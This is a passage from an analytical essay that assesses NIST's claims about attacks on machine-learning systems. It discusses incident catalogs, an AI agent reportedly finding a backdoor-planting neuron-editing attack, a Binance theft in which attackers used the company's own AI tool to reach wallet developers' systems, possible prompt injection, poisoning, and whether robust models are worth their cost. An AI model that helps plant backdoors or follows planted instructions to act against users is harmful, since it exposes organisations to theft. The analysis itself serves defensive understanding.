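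Even an accurate total would count researchers' exercises, such as the Proofpoint bypass, alongside crimes such as the wig fraud. A catalog of 5 incidents and 10 exercises would grow from 15 entries to 57 if it added 42 exercises and no new incidents. MITRE's "feasible" grade is for ATLAS techniques that have worked only in research, although Akto writes that every technique in ATLAS traces back to something that actually happened.

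To measure a trend, an analyst would count incidents by the date of the attack and compare the counts with the number of AI systems in use. If incidents doubled while the number of systems grew tenfold, the typical system would have become safer. An analyst can't tell from the total number of case studies whether this has happened or the threat has worsened, so the total provides almost no support for NIST's claim.

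### Attacks that AI agents devise

Raff and colleagues wrote that the significant danger from adversarial attacks is that machine learning could automate the search for vulnerabilities. In February 2026, an AI agent, Claude Code, contributed to this kind of work. Microsoft researchers said it found the central idea behind their attack, described earlier, which plants a backdoor by editing a handful of neurons.

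Finding new attacks used to depend entirely on people. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had to develop three new attack techniques to get past the seven defenses described earlier. An agent that can reliably develop such techniques would remove much of the expert labor from an attack.

The neuron-editing attack is strong evidence that an agent can supply an original idea. It doesn't show how often agents would succeed against defenses in general, and the agent worked with researchers who had full access to the models. Agents can also help defenders, as the AI-built detector for that attack showed.

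Automation could still change the economics behind the argument about gradients. Suppose an attack would earn a criminal $5,000 but take $20,000 of expert time to develop. If an agent could do the same work for $200, the attack would become profitable without any change in the criminal's skill or the victim's defenses.

NIST's second premise is therefore clearly true of research, where attacks once added innocent words to spam and now use one agent to corrupt another. The change among real attackers is less even. Some recent attacks involve more stages and more automation than early spam did, but the Cline attacker used plain English and a copied prompt. The evidence doesn't show that criminals' attacks have become "steadily" more sophisticated.

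### The Binance theft

Attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to steal $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange on October 29, 2026. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarizes the company's account of the attack.

| Date | What the attackers did | Part played by Binance's AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got an employee on the wallet team to download software they had tampered with | None reported |
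| September | Held a fake job interview, after which a second engineer downloaded malicious code | None reported |
| October 20 | Used a compromised computer and the AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems | Helped them reach the two systems |
| October 29 | Used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script | None reported |

Binance discovered the first intrusion, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. On the day of the theft, they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. They continued to transfer various currencies for almost four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejected the accusation.

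In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the use of the victim's AI was new. The other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and permissions that were too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. He also called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Cline attack had raised it eight months earlier, though with far smaller consequences.

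*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. If so, AI could have made the fake interview more convincing. But using a chatbot to deceive someone is an attack on a person, which is outside NIST's subject.

Even the step on October 20 may not have been an attack on machine learning. The published accounts do not explain what the attackers asked the tool to do or why it complied. If they used an engineer's account to give it ordinary commands, and the tool had permission to reach other employees' computers, they exploited stolen access and the model worked as designed. If they planted text that made the tool act against another user's wishes, or wrote prompts that made it ignore its restrictions, they used prompt injection.

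The theft shows that an AI tool can help an intruder move through a company, but without a log of the tool's inputs, it does not show that anyone fooled the model.

It is also hard to say how much the tool mattered. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and had spent months on the operation, so they might have reached the wallet developers some other way. The tool may still have saved them time or helped them avoid an alarm. The theft did not require the wallets' secret keys. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no sign of leaked keys and that the attackers had submitted unauthorized withdrawals through one of its own services.

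### Whether the impact has grown

The answer depends heavily on how one classifies the Binance theft, in which the role of the model is unclear. The largest earlier loss described here was $77 million, in the Chinese tax fraud, and the wig fraud against California cost at least $3.4 million. Adding the Binance theft would bring the total to about $6.38 billion, almost 99 percent of it from that one case. Binance later froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, but the remaining $3.45 billion would still be far larger than the other losses.

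Leaving Binance out reverses the apparent trend. The tax fraudsters got past the face recognition system in 2018, seven years before NIST's statement, and none of the later attacks described here has a larger confirmed loss. That doesn't show that harm has declined, since victims may keep losses secret and many effects have no obvious price, such as Tay's offensive posts or the software that the Cline attacker installed on strangers' computers. A few cases with such different kinds of harm can't establish a steady increase either.

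The damage an attack could do has grown, because agents can take actions that a spam filter can't. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack's impact can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. The permissions of Cline's agent were one such weakness. The growth in potential damage supports a warning about future losses better than a claim that past losses rose steadily.

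### Whether most companies need robust models

Raff and colleagues argue against robust models for most companies, and their case is stronger because most real attacks are simple and the losses from them are uncertain. Robust models are less accurate, as discussed earlier, and Raff and colleagues estimate that training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. They also cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the problem.

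They divide attacks by type and by the attacker's knowledge, which gives nine combinations. A robust model is an important defense in only two of them, black-box and gray-box evasion. They consider white-box attacks, such as the altered medical scan in their example, impractical. Differential privacy can counter attempts to extract training data, and checks on where data came from can prevent much poisoning. Even gray-box evasion is harder than laboratory results suggest. In one realistic test they cite, gray-box attacks succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for white-box attacks.

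Some of these judgments already look too confident. Raff and colleagues put the probability of a poisoning attack at about zero for an average company, but attackers had made several large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter. Raff and colleagues also doubted that anyone would steal a model when building one would be easier, but in 2026 American companies accused competitors of sending millions of prompts to copy their models' abilities. The probabilities in the grid are the researchers' own judgments and may not apply to a company with unusual data or determined rivals.

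The main argument still holds despite these objections, because a robust model is only one possible defense. A robust model would not stop distillation or have kept Cline's agent from running commands that its developers had allowed. Raff and colleagues do not expect their advice to hold forever, because they think adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security. They advise companies that supply models to many customers to prepare first, along with the banks and governments mentioned earlier.
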